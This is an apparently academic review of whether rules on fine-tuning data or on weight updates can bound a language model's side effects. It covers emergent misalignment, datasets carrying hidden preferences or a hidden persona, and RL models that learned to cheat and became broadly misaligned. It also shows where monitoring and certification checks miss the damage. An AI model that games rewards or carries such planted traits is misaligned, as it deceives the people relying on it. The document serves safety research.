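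In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehavior. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model or the kind of misbehavior. In EMERGE, the size of the shift depended heavily on the model, but that comparison covered only harmful datasets. Chen and colleagues also included harmless ones, which increases the share of the variation that the dataset explains.

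### Distance from the training data

The most direct test of the view comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They begin with the starting model, before any fine-tuning. They run it on the training prompts and record its activations at the last token of each prompt, in one of the middle layers. This turns every prompt into a long list of numbers. The average of these lists is the centroid of the training data, μ. They then run the same model on an evaluation prompt x, record its activations a(x), and compute the cosine distance

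d(x) = 1 − (a(x) · μ) / (|a(x)| |μ|)

where the bars denote the length of a list of numbers, viewed as an arrow. The distance is 0 if the two arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Only after measuring these distances do Li and colleagues fine-tune the model. They then collect its answers to the evaluation prompts, and another model, GPT-5.4, scores each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (deeply harmful).

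Li and colleagues repeated this for 12 combinations of six open-weight models and four datasets. The datasets were the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The evaluation prompts were 822 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and averaged the harm scores in each group.

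The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to groups of prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning it was about −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already getting worse answers.

The two-weight model from earlier suggests why this should work. Its side effect, (r · s)/(r · r), equals the cosine of the angle between the training input r and the bystander s, multiplied by the length of s and divided by the length of r. Cosine distance therefore accounts for the angle but ignores the lengths, which also affect the size of the side effect.

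Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar pattern inside the model. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on bad financial advice or insecure code and measured how the activations on each prompt shifted. Evaluation prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted more like the training prompts. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84 percent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 percent.

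### What a correlation over groups of prompts can show

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the ordering, so here it compares the groups' order by distance from the training data with their order by average harm. It would be −1 if average harm fell with every step away from the training data, whether the scores fell from 80 to 10 or from 2 to 1. It doesn't measure how large the effect is or the distance at which it stops.

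Averaging within groups also makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose that distance explains 5 percent of the variation in harm between individual prompts, a correlation of −0.22, and the other 95 percent is unrelated scatter. Averaging over 20 prompts with nearly the same distance leaves the 5 percent intact but divides the variance of the scatter by 20, from 95 to 4.75. Distance now explains 5/9.75, or 51 percent, of the variation between groups, and the correlation becomes −0.72. Li and colleagues report an ordinary correlation of −0.718 over their groups, so their result is compatible with a weak relationship for individual prompts. Some of the scatter would be measurement noise, since they took one answer per prompt and their automatic judge's scores correlated at only 0.6 with a person's.

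Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual prompts. They took 50 or 100 answers to each question, which removes much of the noise, and fitted a regression from the starting model's activations to the scores after fine-tuning. On prompts left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation, leaving at least half unexplained. Fitting the regression also requires answers from an already fine-tuned model, so it can extend a set of test results to new prompts but cannot be used to approve a dataset before training.

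In the distance study, Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each model, which could make the method look more predictive than it would be in practice. A developer making a real forecast would have to pick the layer without knowing which one would correlate best. Li and colleagues found the same trend in many other layers, so the choice probably affects how strong the correlation is more than whether it exists.

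They also selected the prompts, starting with 2,000 and keeping only the 822 to which a small model, instructed to be evil, gave a clearly harmful answer. This makes sense, because a request to translate "good morning" gives a misaligned model little opportunity to do harm, but it means that the prompts aren't typical requests. The selection does not explain the trend, however, because the average correlation on all 2,000 prompts was still −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code.

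A more serious complication is that open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than a request to fix a sentence's grammar. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly be a stand-in for open-endedness. The comparison with the starting models does not settle this, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers won't give many to open-ended prompts either. This is less of a concern for the insecure-code results, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

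The correlation also depends on the distance measure. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance on Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign, and prompts farther from the training data drew more harmful answers. In this model, the activations for all the prompts point in nearly the same direction, so straight-line distance mostly reflects their length. Groups of prompts with longer activations also drew more harmful answers. The two-weight model would predict this pattern, although Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

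These results support predicting that harm will be greater, on average, for prompts near the training data, but they do not bound the harm for any particular prompt.

### The same content in another format

If representations determine where side effects appear, then changing how the model represents the data should change the side effects even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets. In the bad medical advice, for example, a person asks whether a new exercise routine affects their eligibility to donate blood. The rewritten version presents the same question and wrong answer as a programming task. They also turned a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, into programming tasks, and rewrote the insecure code as requests for advice.

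Changing only the format, from advice to code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. The standard test questions are conversational, so the result fits the idea that training data affects a model's answers more when it resembles the test prompts. A filter that looked only for bad medical advice would have treated both versions alike.

Rewriting a dataset changes the responses as well as the prompts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. Training a model to write a function that returns bad advice differs somewhat from training it to give the advice. Misalignment also fell by only about half, so "use code format" would be a poor safety rule.

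Response length, another superficial property of the data, also matters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of repeated fine-tuning on bad and good examples, initially found that a few good examples could reverse misalignment almost at once, but traced most of that quick recovery to a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Someone who writes a data rule in terms of topic, or even of good and bad content, could easily overlook response length.

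### Small changes in wording

The distance measure is weakest when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning stays the same. Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to the eight standard questions, using 200 random variations, and collected 30 answers to each altered prompt. The additions left the meaning almost unchanged, yet the harm scores for versions of the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

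Distance barely predicted which versions would be worse. Its rank correlation with harm was between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models, and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases of the questions. A worst-case bound has to hold for every wording, but here wording alone could move a model most of the way from harmless to harmful answers, and distance did not predict these shifts.

The variation was partly predictable, though. Li and colleagues fitted a direction in the activations, a list of weights v, so that (a(x) − μ) · v matched the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 prompts as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. On the altered questions, this product correlated with harm at 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The starting model's activations therefore contain information about the effect of wording that a single distance leaves out.

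But finding the direction v requires the fine-tuned model's answers, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to train on the data. After training, it could help the developer choose which wordings to test next.

### Predicting behavior without fine-tuning

Distance indicates where a change is likely to appear, but a developer also wants to know what the change will be. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to find out without updating any weights. They run the starting model on each training example, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and average them over the dataset. Call the average for one layer h. They then ask the starting model test questions and add a multiple of h to its activations as it answers:

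ã = a + αh

The number α sets how strongly h is added. The idea is that h contains weak traces of whatever the examples have in common, including a preference that no example mentions. Adding h should make the traces strong enough to show in the answers, roughly as fine-tuning would.

Wang and colleagues built four datasets, each meant to carry a hidden preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They had people and language models remove examples that seemed connected to the subject, so the panda data, for instance, included continuations of number lists. They also used ordinary instruction-following examples, with and without safety topics, and the secure and insecure code. To test for the preferences, they asked the models for their favorite animal, place or leader. For the other data, they counted unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around a model's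 safeguards.

The results for Qwen3-14B, in percent of answers, were as follows:

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference: pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Hidden preference: United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Hidden preference: Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Hidden preference: New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Instructions with safety topics | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 |
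| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in the preference datasets, and adding a random vector instead of h did not reproduce the preferences, which makes the panda and UK predictions impressive. For the panda data, the method also took only about 450 seconds of computing on a single chip, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning.

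The predictions are much less reassuring as a basis for limits. Seven of the eight had the right direction, but all eight predictions were increases, so always predicting an increase would have done equally well. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of 13 points, and the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared. The New York preference also fell, to 0.8 percent, after fine-tuning on comparison data with no hidden preference, so the cause was probably something the two datasets shared, which the method did not detect.

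The strength α is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, aiming for the strongest expression of the behavior that still left the text coherent. This favors predictions of an increase. The Reagan prediction rises and then collapses as α grows, because the model begins to produce nonsense. With the safety-topic data, subtracting h at strength 2 raised the unsafe rate to 48 percent, about as much as adding it did. At least in that case, some of the predicted rise seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, and not from what the data contains. (A random vector lowered the rate, however, so not every disturbance has this effect.)

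The method needs access to activations, which companies usually don't give to customers who fine-tune their proprietary models. Chen and colleagues tried the closest substitute available without that access, which is how often the starting model already picks the misaligned answer on a multiple-choice test. When they compared cases where misbehavior increased with cases where it did not, this substitute ranked the pair correctly 41 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The developer could apply a rule of this kind to a customer's data, but the customer could not use it without the developer's help.

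### What a rule using distance would leave out

To apply a data rule based on distance, a developer could first list prompts on which behavior should not change, such as requests for help with violence or questions about medication. For each proposed dataset, the developer would run the starting model on the training prompts, compute the centroid, and reject the dataset if any listed prompt had a distance below a threshold d₀, set using earlier fine-tunings. The check requires no training and little computing, and the rule would apply to data on any topic.

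The centroid is a poor summary of mixed data. Suppose the model represents a protected prompt as (1, 0), and a dataset has 90 percent of its prompts at (0, 1) and 10 percent at (1, 0). The centroid is (0.1, 0.9), and its cosine distance from the protected prompt is about 0.89, close to the value of 1 for a right angle. The rule would accept this dataset even though one prompt in ten coincides with the protected one. The Hitler biography data was a similar mixture. Measuring the distance to the nearest training prompt would avoid this problem, but the correlation of −0.73 is for the centroid and may not hold for that distance.

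Distances between prompts also don't take the responses into account. The insecure-code dataset and its secure-code control contain the same requests, so their prompts have the same centroid, at the same distance from any other prompt, yet training on them has very different side effects. At best, distance predicts which prompts a change will affect, so the rule would also need to cover what the model learns from the responses.

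In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) attempt something close to that second part. They study preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. Their method finds what distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones using features, which are patterns in a model's activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts. A developer can then decide which of those differences the model should learn. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, they rewrote 5 percent of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or formality, then tried to block those traits. Prompts that explained the trait away, changes to the activations during training and changes to the reward all reduced the traits substantially. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits. This is discouraging for rules that limit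 data, because removing tokens is the only one of these methods that works purely by exclusion.

Subliminal learning is harder to predict from the distance between training prompts and test prompts. A request to continue a list of numbers is presumably far from a question about favorite animals, yet training a model on such lists can change its answer. Li and colleagues tested only openly harmful datasets, so their trend might not hold for data like these lists.

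Another possible rule is to screen examples one at a time. Some researchers have traced the loss of refusals to a few examples whose gradients conflict with the directions in the weights that matter for safety, which suggests removing only those examples. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety broke down to a comparable degree without such examples, so removing them does not prevent the damage, although they are enough to cause it.

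All of these rules rely on measurements of the starting model. Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which gives some reason to trust such measurements. However, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a way they could mislead. It analyzes fine-tuning that at first moves the weights at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, so the early steps do no harm. The curvature of the training loss can then bend the path toward those directions. Under three conditions on the geometry, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A tenth of the way through training, the damage would be only a ten-thousandth of its final size, so a check at that stage would probably detect nothing. A developer could repeat the measurements throughout training, but the safeguard would then depend on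 monitoring how the weights change as well as on choosing the data.

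## The case for limiting the update instead of the data

A developer who has to monitor how the weights change might as well limit the change itself. This proposal comes from continual learning, the field that studies how to train one network on a series of tasks. Because the tasks share the same weights, training on any data can disturb performance on any task, but a limit on the update applies whatever the data. Developers can easily enforce a limit on changes to the weights, but it is hard to translate that into the limit on behavior they want.

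### Interference between tasks

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums in which one number was 1, such as 3 + 1. Once it had learned these, they trained it on sums in which one number was 2. The network learned the new sums but quickly lost the old ones, even though the two sets do not conflict. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

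The cause is the same gradient overlap that produces other side effects. Abro and Tahir (2026) point out in *Spectral Unforgetting* that the ordinary training loss does not protect unrelated abilities.

### What language models lose, and how much comes back

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small language models separately on each of seven tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks from other areas. Thirteen of the 14 lost at least 3 points on at least one benchmark. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. Of the 126 benchmark scores, 55 rose by at least 3 points and only 30 fell by that much, so an average would have hidden this drop.

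Losses are usually milder in the models that companies and research groups release. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, because learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another. It also subtracted the losses that luck would produce. If a model guesses at random both times on questions with two options, it will seem to forget a quarter of them (0.5 × 0.5). After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate and was worst for culture and factual knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less.

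A model's accuracy can stay stable while many of its answers change. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 medical questions and then tested it on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. Its accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9 percent of its answers there changed. Rerunning the original model with different batching, which slightly alters the arithmetic, changed only 0.7 percent.

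Models retain some of what they seem to forget. In one experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 percent to around 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers could restore accuracy to nearly 100 percent from any point in those 150 steps, and to 96 percent from the end of training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt can sometimes bring back an ability that seemed lost, so a single accuracy score can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just isn't using it.

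Abro and Tahir recovered lost abilities without retraining. They took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, split each matrix of differences into components of decreasing strength, and deleted the weak ones, which they regard as mostly noise from training. On average, this restored 81 percent of the performance lost on the damaged benchmarks and kept 97 percent of the accuracy on the trained task. It also reversed about 88 percent of the collapse in math. Most of that damage was evidently not necessary for learning the medical questions, which is a good argument for limiting updates. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and added a small network that corrects the model on general prompts. Models with this addition reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average general score.

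If the goal is to bound behavior, a recoverable loss of ability counts as much as a permanent one, because a user who asks the medical model a math question gets a wrong answer in both cases.

Low forgetting on benchmarks is also weak evidence about behavior they don't test. Harmon and colleagues found minimal forgetting in the s1.1 reasoning models, but Yong and Bach found that these models answered most harmful requests. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

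### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to move the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Write θ* for the weights before the update. Training then minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures the importance of weight i. It is the average, over old data, of the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. A weight that barely affects the old outputs can move almost freely.

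The penalty approximates the KL divergence between the new and old models on the old data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*. At θ = θ* the two models agree and the divergence is zero. Since it can never be negative, this is its minimum, and its slope there is zero too. The first term that remains for a small change Δ is therefore quadratic:

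KL ≈ ½ Σ F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

The sum runs over all pairs of weights. EWC keeps only the terms in which i and j are the same, because a table of all pairs would be far too large to store.

If the penalty were exactly λ times the average KL divergence on the old data, it would bound that divergence for any new dataset. The penalty is zero at the start of training, so the total loss there is L_new(θ*). The loss on the new data is never negative, so if training ends with a total loss no higher than L_new(θ*), the final penalty is also at most L_new(θ*), and the average divergence is at most L_new(θ*)/λ. With a starting loss of 2 nats and λ = 100, that limit is 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation distance on the old data is at most 0.1.

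EWC's approximations remove this guarantee. Suppose ten weights contribute equally to one output and an update raises each by 0.1. The output moves by 1, and the full quadratic term is proportional to 1² = 1. EWC adds the ten separate squares and gets 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, a tenth of the right value. With a million such weights, it would be too small by a factor of a million. The quadratic formula also holds only near θ*, and the F_i describe only the inputs used to estimate them, so a prompt unlike any of the old data has no protection.

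An L2 penalty, the simplest relative of EWC, treats all weights as equally important. Usama and Qadir tested one on the medical update and on another that taught models to classify science and technology news as business. They also tested a form of replay, which mixes old material into the training. Without either method, the updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed 9.9 to 30.5 percent of answers outside the subject of the training data. With either one, the updates changed 6.5 to 20.4 percent.

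### Protecting stored examples

Gradient projection replaces the penalty with a strict condition. The developer stores some old examples and computes the gradient of the model's output on each. Before every training step, the method removes from the proposed change Δθ whatever lies along those gradients, so that for each stored example x_i

∇f(x_i, θ) · Δθ = 0

The left side is the first-order change in the output on x_i, so a small step leaves that output almost unchanged. Gradient episodic memory, a looser version from 2017, rules out only steps that would raise the loss on the stored examples.

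This guarantee covers only the stored examples and prompts whose gradients are combinations of the stored gradients. If each example has one protected output, 1,000 examples rule out at most 1,000 directions of movement in a model with billions of weights. The guarantee also covers only the first-order change, but real steps have some length and the gradients shift during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes how curvature can carry an initially harmless update into directions that matter for safety.

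The side effects of an update can depend heavily on the model. Usama and Qadir tested AlphaEdit, a projection method for correcting individual facts, alongside a similar method without projection. The two methods changed 2.4 to 3.6 percent of answers outside the edited facts in Qwen2.5-7B, but 7.7 to 18.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is cruder but often works better. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row and measured how far accuracy on each of the first seven had fallen by the end. The average drop was 13.9 points with plain SFT, 4.3 points when they added old examples equal to 1 percent of each new dataset, and 2.3 points when the model's own best answers replaced the original answers in those examples. Raising the share of examples with the model's own answers to 10 percent cut the drop to 0.65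 points.

Replaying a language model's original training data is usually impractical because the data is secret and enormous. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model write a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produces passages that look like its original training data. Penalizing changes to its predictions for those passages while teaching it a chip-design language almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on text collected for a different model caused more forgetting than no replay. So even for replay, a rule such as "mix in general text" can increase forgetting.

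Replay also requires spare capacity in the model. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that it had little capacity left, and it could then learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Replay gives no guarantee for prompts outside the replayed set and only a weak one for prompts inside it. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how far one training step can move the model on old prompts, but it covers only the part of the step that comes from the replayed examples, so it does not restrict how the new examples change the weights.

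### LoRA limits directions, not distance

LoRA restricts the shape of the update. If it learns an addition of rank 1 to a weight matrix W, the update is the product of a column b and a row a, and an input h to that layer produces an extra output of

ΔW h = b (a · h)

The extra output always points along b, and the input only determines how much of b the layer adds. The formula doesn't limit the length of b or which prompts the update affects. Multiplying b by 1,000 makes the extra output 1,000 times as large and leaves the rank at 1.

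A fine-tuning update limited to one direction can still cause broad harm. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. They add that safety constraints designed for LoRA, such as penalties during training, reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it.

Comparisons with full fine-tuning give mixed results. In Abro and Tahir's tests, LoRA avoided about 86 percent of the damage to other benchmarks but missed nearly all the improvements that full fine-tuning happened to bring. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In the medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, the learning rate mattered at least as much as the number of weights trained. Full fine-tuning changed 6.1 percent of answers outside medicine at the lowest rate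 Usama and Qadir tried and 12.7 percent at a rate ten times higher. LoRA changed 9.9 percent.

### Why a small change in the weights guarantees so little

A developer could also simply cap the total distance that the weights may move. Let r be the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If the output f on a prompt x cannot change faster than L per unit of distance, then

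|f(x, θ + Δ) − f(x, θ)| ≤ L r

L is a Lipschitz constant. The inequality holds for any training data, and if L is valid for all prompts, the inequality gives the worst-case bound that rules about the data did not.

L can be large enough to make the bound loose. In a network of 50 layers that each multiply their input by a single weight, an input of 1 gives an output of 1 if every weight is 1. If an update raises every weight by 0.1, the output becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it instead raises half the weights by 0.1 and lowers the other half by the same amount, the output is (1.1 × 0.9)²⁵, or about 0.78. Both updates have a length of about 0.71, but the first changes the output by about 116 and the second by about 0.22. A bound based only on length must allow for the larger change, so L must be at least 164 here.

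Language models have thousands of numbers in each layer, and their provable value of L is enormous. When f is a probability, the bound is uninformative once L r exceeds 1. Keeping L r below 0.01 would require an update too small to teach the model anything useful.

Shorter updates often do less harm in practice, even without a useful proof that they will, but they also weaken the change the training was meant to make. When Usama and Qadir kept only a quarter of each LoRA update, 4.4 to 7.5 percent of answers outside the subject still changed. Their training was meant to make models file science and technology articles under business. The full updates raised the share filed that way by 83 percentage points, and the shortened ones raised it by only 36 to 45. Harmon and colleagues averaged fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which also shortens the update, and found that this did not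 reliably reduce forgetting. For two of their three models, mixing in even a little of the original made performance worse.

A company can at least prove to outsiders that it kept to such a limit. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing the weights, that an update has a small norm, has low rank or changes few weights. For GPT-2, a small early language model, the proof is 1.7 megabytes and a computer can check it in about 10 milliseconds. But the paper states that the method constrains only how the weights change, not how the model behaves.

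### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a proven limit on behavior, and for every prompt. Its original purpose was to stop people from learning about individuals from statistics or models based on their data. Suppose a training procedure involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

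P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S)

An outcome can be anything about the trained model, including its answer to a particular question. With ε = 1, changing one record can multiply the probability of a harmful answer by at most 2.72, however carefully someone chose that record. (These probabilities account for randomness in both training and sampling a response.) To get this kind of guarantee, developers cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to every training step. The usual version of the guarantee also adds a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

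The procedure limits every record's influence, so nobody has to judge which records are dangerous. It would apply the same limit to a list of numbers from an owl-loving teacher model as to any other example.

The guarantee weakens as more records change. Moving from D to a dataset that differs in k records takes k single changes. Each can multiply the probability by e^ε, so the limit becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ten records, the factor is about 22,000, and a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could become certain without violating the guarantee. The data that gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona contained 90 biographical examples. For 90 changed records, the factor would be about 10³⁹.

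A smaller ε does not solve this, because an ε small enough to limit the influence of the whole dataset also prevents the model from learning much from it. The insecure-code dataset had about 6,000 examples, so keeping the factor for all of them at 2.72 would require an ε of 1/6,000. No response could then be more than 2.72 times as likely after training on this dataset as after training on any other 6,000 examples. That limit applies to wanted changes too. If some irrelevant dataset of the same size left a model with a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, even the best 6,000 examples could raise that to only 27 percent.

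Differential privacy is better suited to a narrower threat, in which an attacker slips a few bad records into an otherwise trustworthy dataset. With ε = 0.1, ten such records could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72. Differential privacy offers almost no protection to a developer who is worried about the effect of the dataset as a whole.

### Certified updates

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) describes a way to find a region of weights in which a model is sure to keep a required accuracy on an old task, without bounding every possible output. The region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check a box, the method calculates the range of values each layer can produce when the weights vary within their limits, and from that the worst possible accuracy. Developers can then train on any data, with any method,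 as long as they move every weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

This is an average-case bound in the sense of the opening section, and it holds for every training set. It requires independent random samples from the old task and a property with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as accuracy. With 1,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the standard correction for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points.

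Depth is a much bigger obstacle. In the 50-layer network above, letting every weight range from 0.9 to 1.1 allows outputs from 0.005 to 117. The calculated ranges in real networks are wider still, because the method treats quantities that move together as if they could vary separately. In a deep network, the box may have to keep the early layers almost fixed. In their language-model tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided this by freezing the models and training only one linear layer on top, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. A certificate for that layer covers only a tiny part of what fine-tuning normally changes.

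A guarantee for all data can also leave a model little room to learn from new data. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a model whose weights were confined to the certified box reached only 0.20 accuracy on the next task. When the researchers used some examples of that task to decide which weights should have room to move, accuracy rose to 0.73. The guarantee still held for any data, but the higher accuracy depended on knowing roughly what data to expect.

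Usama and Qadir certify the finished update instead. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that declaration, so that nobody can change it later. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on a random sample of real inputs outside the declared set and counts the answers that differ, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

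If the new model changed more than 2 percent of answers outside the declared area, the chance of seeing no change in 149 random inputs from outside that area would be below 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5 percent. So 149 unchanged answers would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 2 percent. A version of the test that lets the developer check the count continually and stop at any time needs 172 unchanged answers.

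None of the ordinary LoRA updates was certified, even at a limit of 5 percent. Usama and Qadir therefore added a training penalty for changing the old model's answers to a set of unlabeled prompts. With a strong penalty, the medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 1.4 percent of answers outside medicine, down from 9.9 percent, and the news update changed 1.1 percent, down from 21.8 percent. Updates trained this way could usually be certified at 5 percent with a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The penalty worked well only when the prompts had the same format as the test questions, but their topic mattered less. In one of the two main models, the penalty also removed part of the small improvement in medical accuracy.

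These certificates limit only the average change, so an update can meet one while changing every answer in one area. One update that taught Qwen2.5-7B false facts changed only 5.3 percent of answers outside its declared area, but about 90 percent of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. The limits also add up over successive updates, so 20 updates certified at 5 percent each could change every answer without breaking the guarantee.

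The method works for multiple-choice questions and other outputs that amount to a decision. On open-ended chat, running the unchanged model with different batching altered the substance of 11 to 21 percent of responses, and no update passed at a threshold of 5 or even 10 percent. Where a certificate is possible, it covers only the model the developer tested, as in an FDA change plan.

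## Whether a small change on the training task means a small change elsewhere

A developer can easily measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model's behavior on the training prompts, using only those prompts and the model's probabilities before and after. Measuring the change on all the other prompts a model might receive is much harder, so it would be useful if a small change on the training task meant a small change everywhere else. Experiments from 2025 suggest that this often holds for forgetting. Later experiments found exceptions, and the mathematical guarantee covers only prompts like those the developer measured.

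### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT and RL on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

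Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models each with RL and SFT and compared the best trade-offs between the two. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed. The SFT models that reached similar performance lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The researchers studied the cause of forgetting in a toy problem that they could run many times. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the task had many correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became on clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p‖q), averaged over the new task's inputs, where p is the network's output distribution before fine-tuning and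 q is its distribution afterwards. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. Total variation distance explained 80 percent, and measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the curve for KL divergence explained 71 percent.

In the toy problem, the researchers could also identify the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to answer. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network matched RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from learning from answers close to the model's own, and SFT can have the same advantage if it is given such answers.

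A calculation shows why RL tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model p answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, in many different wordings. Removing its wrong answers and scaling up the probabilities of the rest gives a model q that is always right, with a divergence KL(q‖p) of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats. No model that is always right can have a smaller divergence. SFT might instead teach the model to always give one particular correct response. If the starting model gave that response 1 time in 500, the divergence is ln 500, or about 6.2 nats.

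Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution, under conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. The proof concerns KL(q‖p), but their best predictor was KL(p‖q), so the theory does not fully explain the measurements. The closest solution can also be harmful, because it may exploit any flaw in the reward. The models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's production RL became broadly misaligned.

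### Larger distances with less forgetting

In concurrent work, *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on the puzzles raised puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered accuracy elsewhere by an average of 36.4 points. RL raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere.

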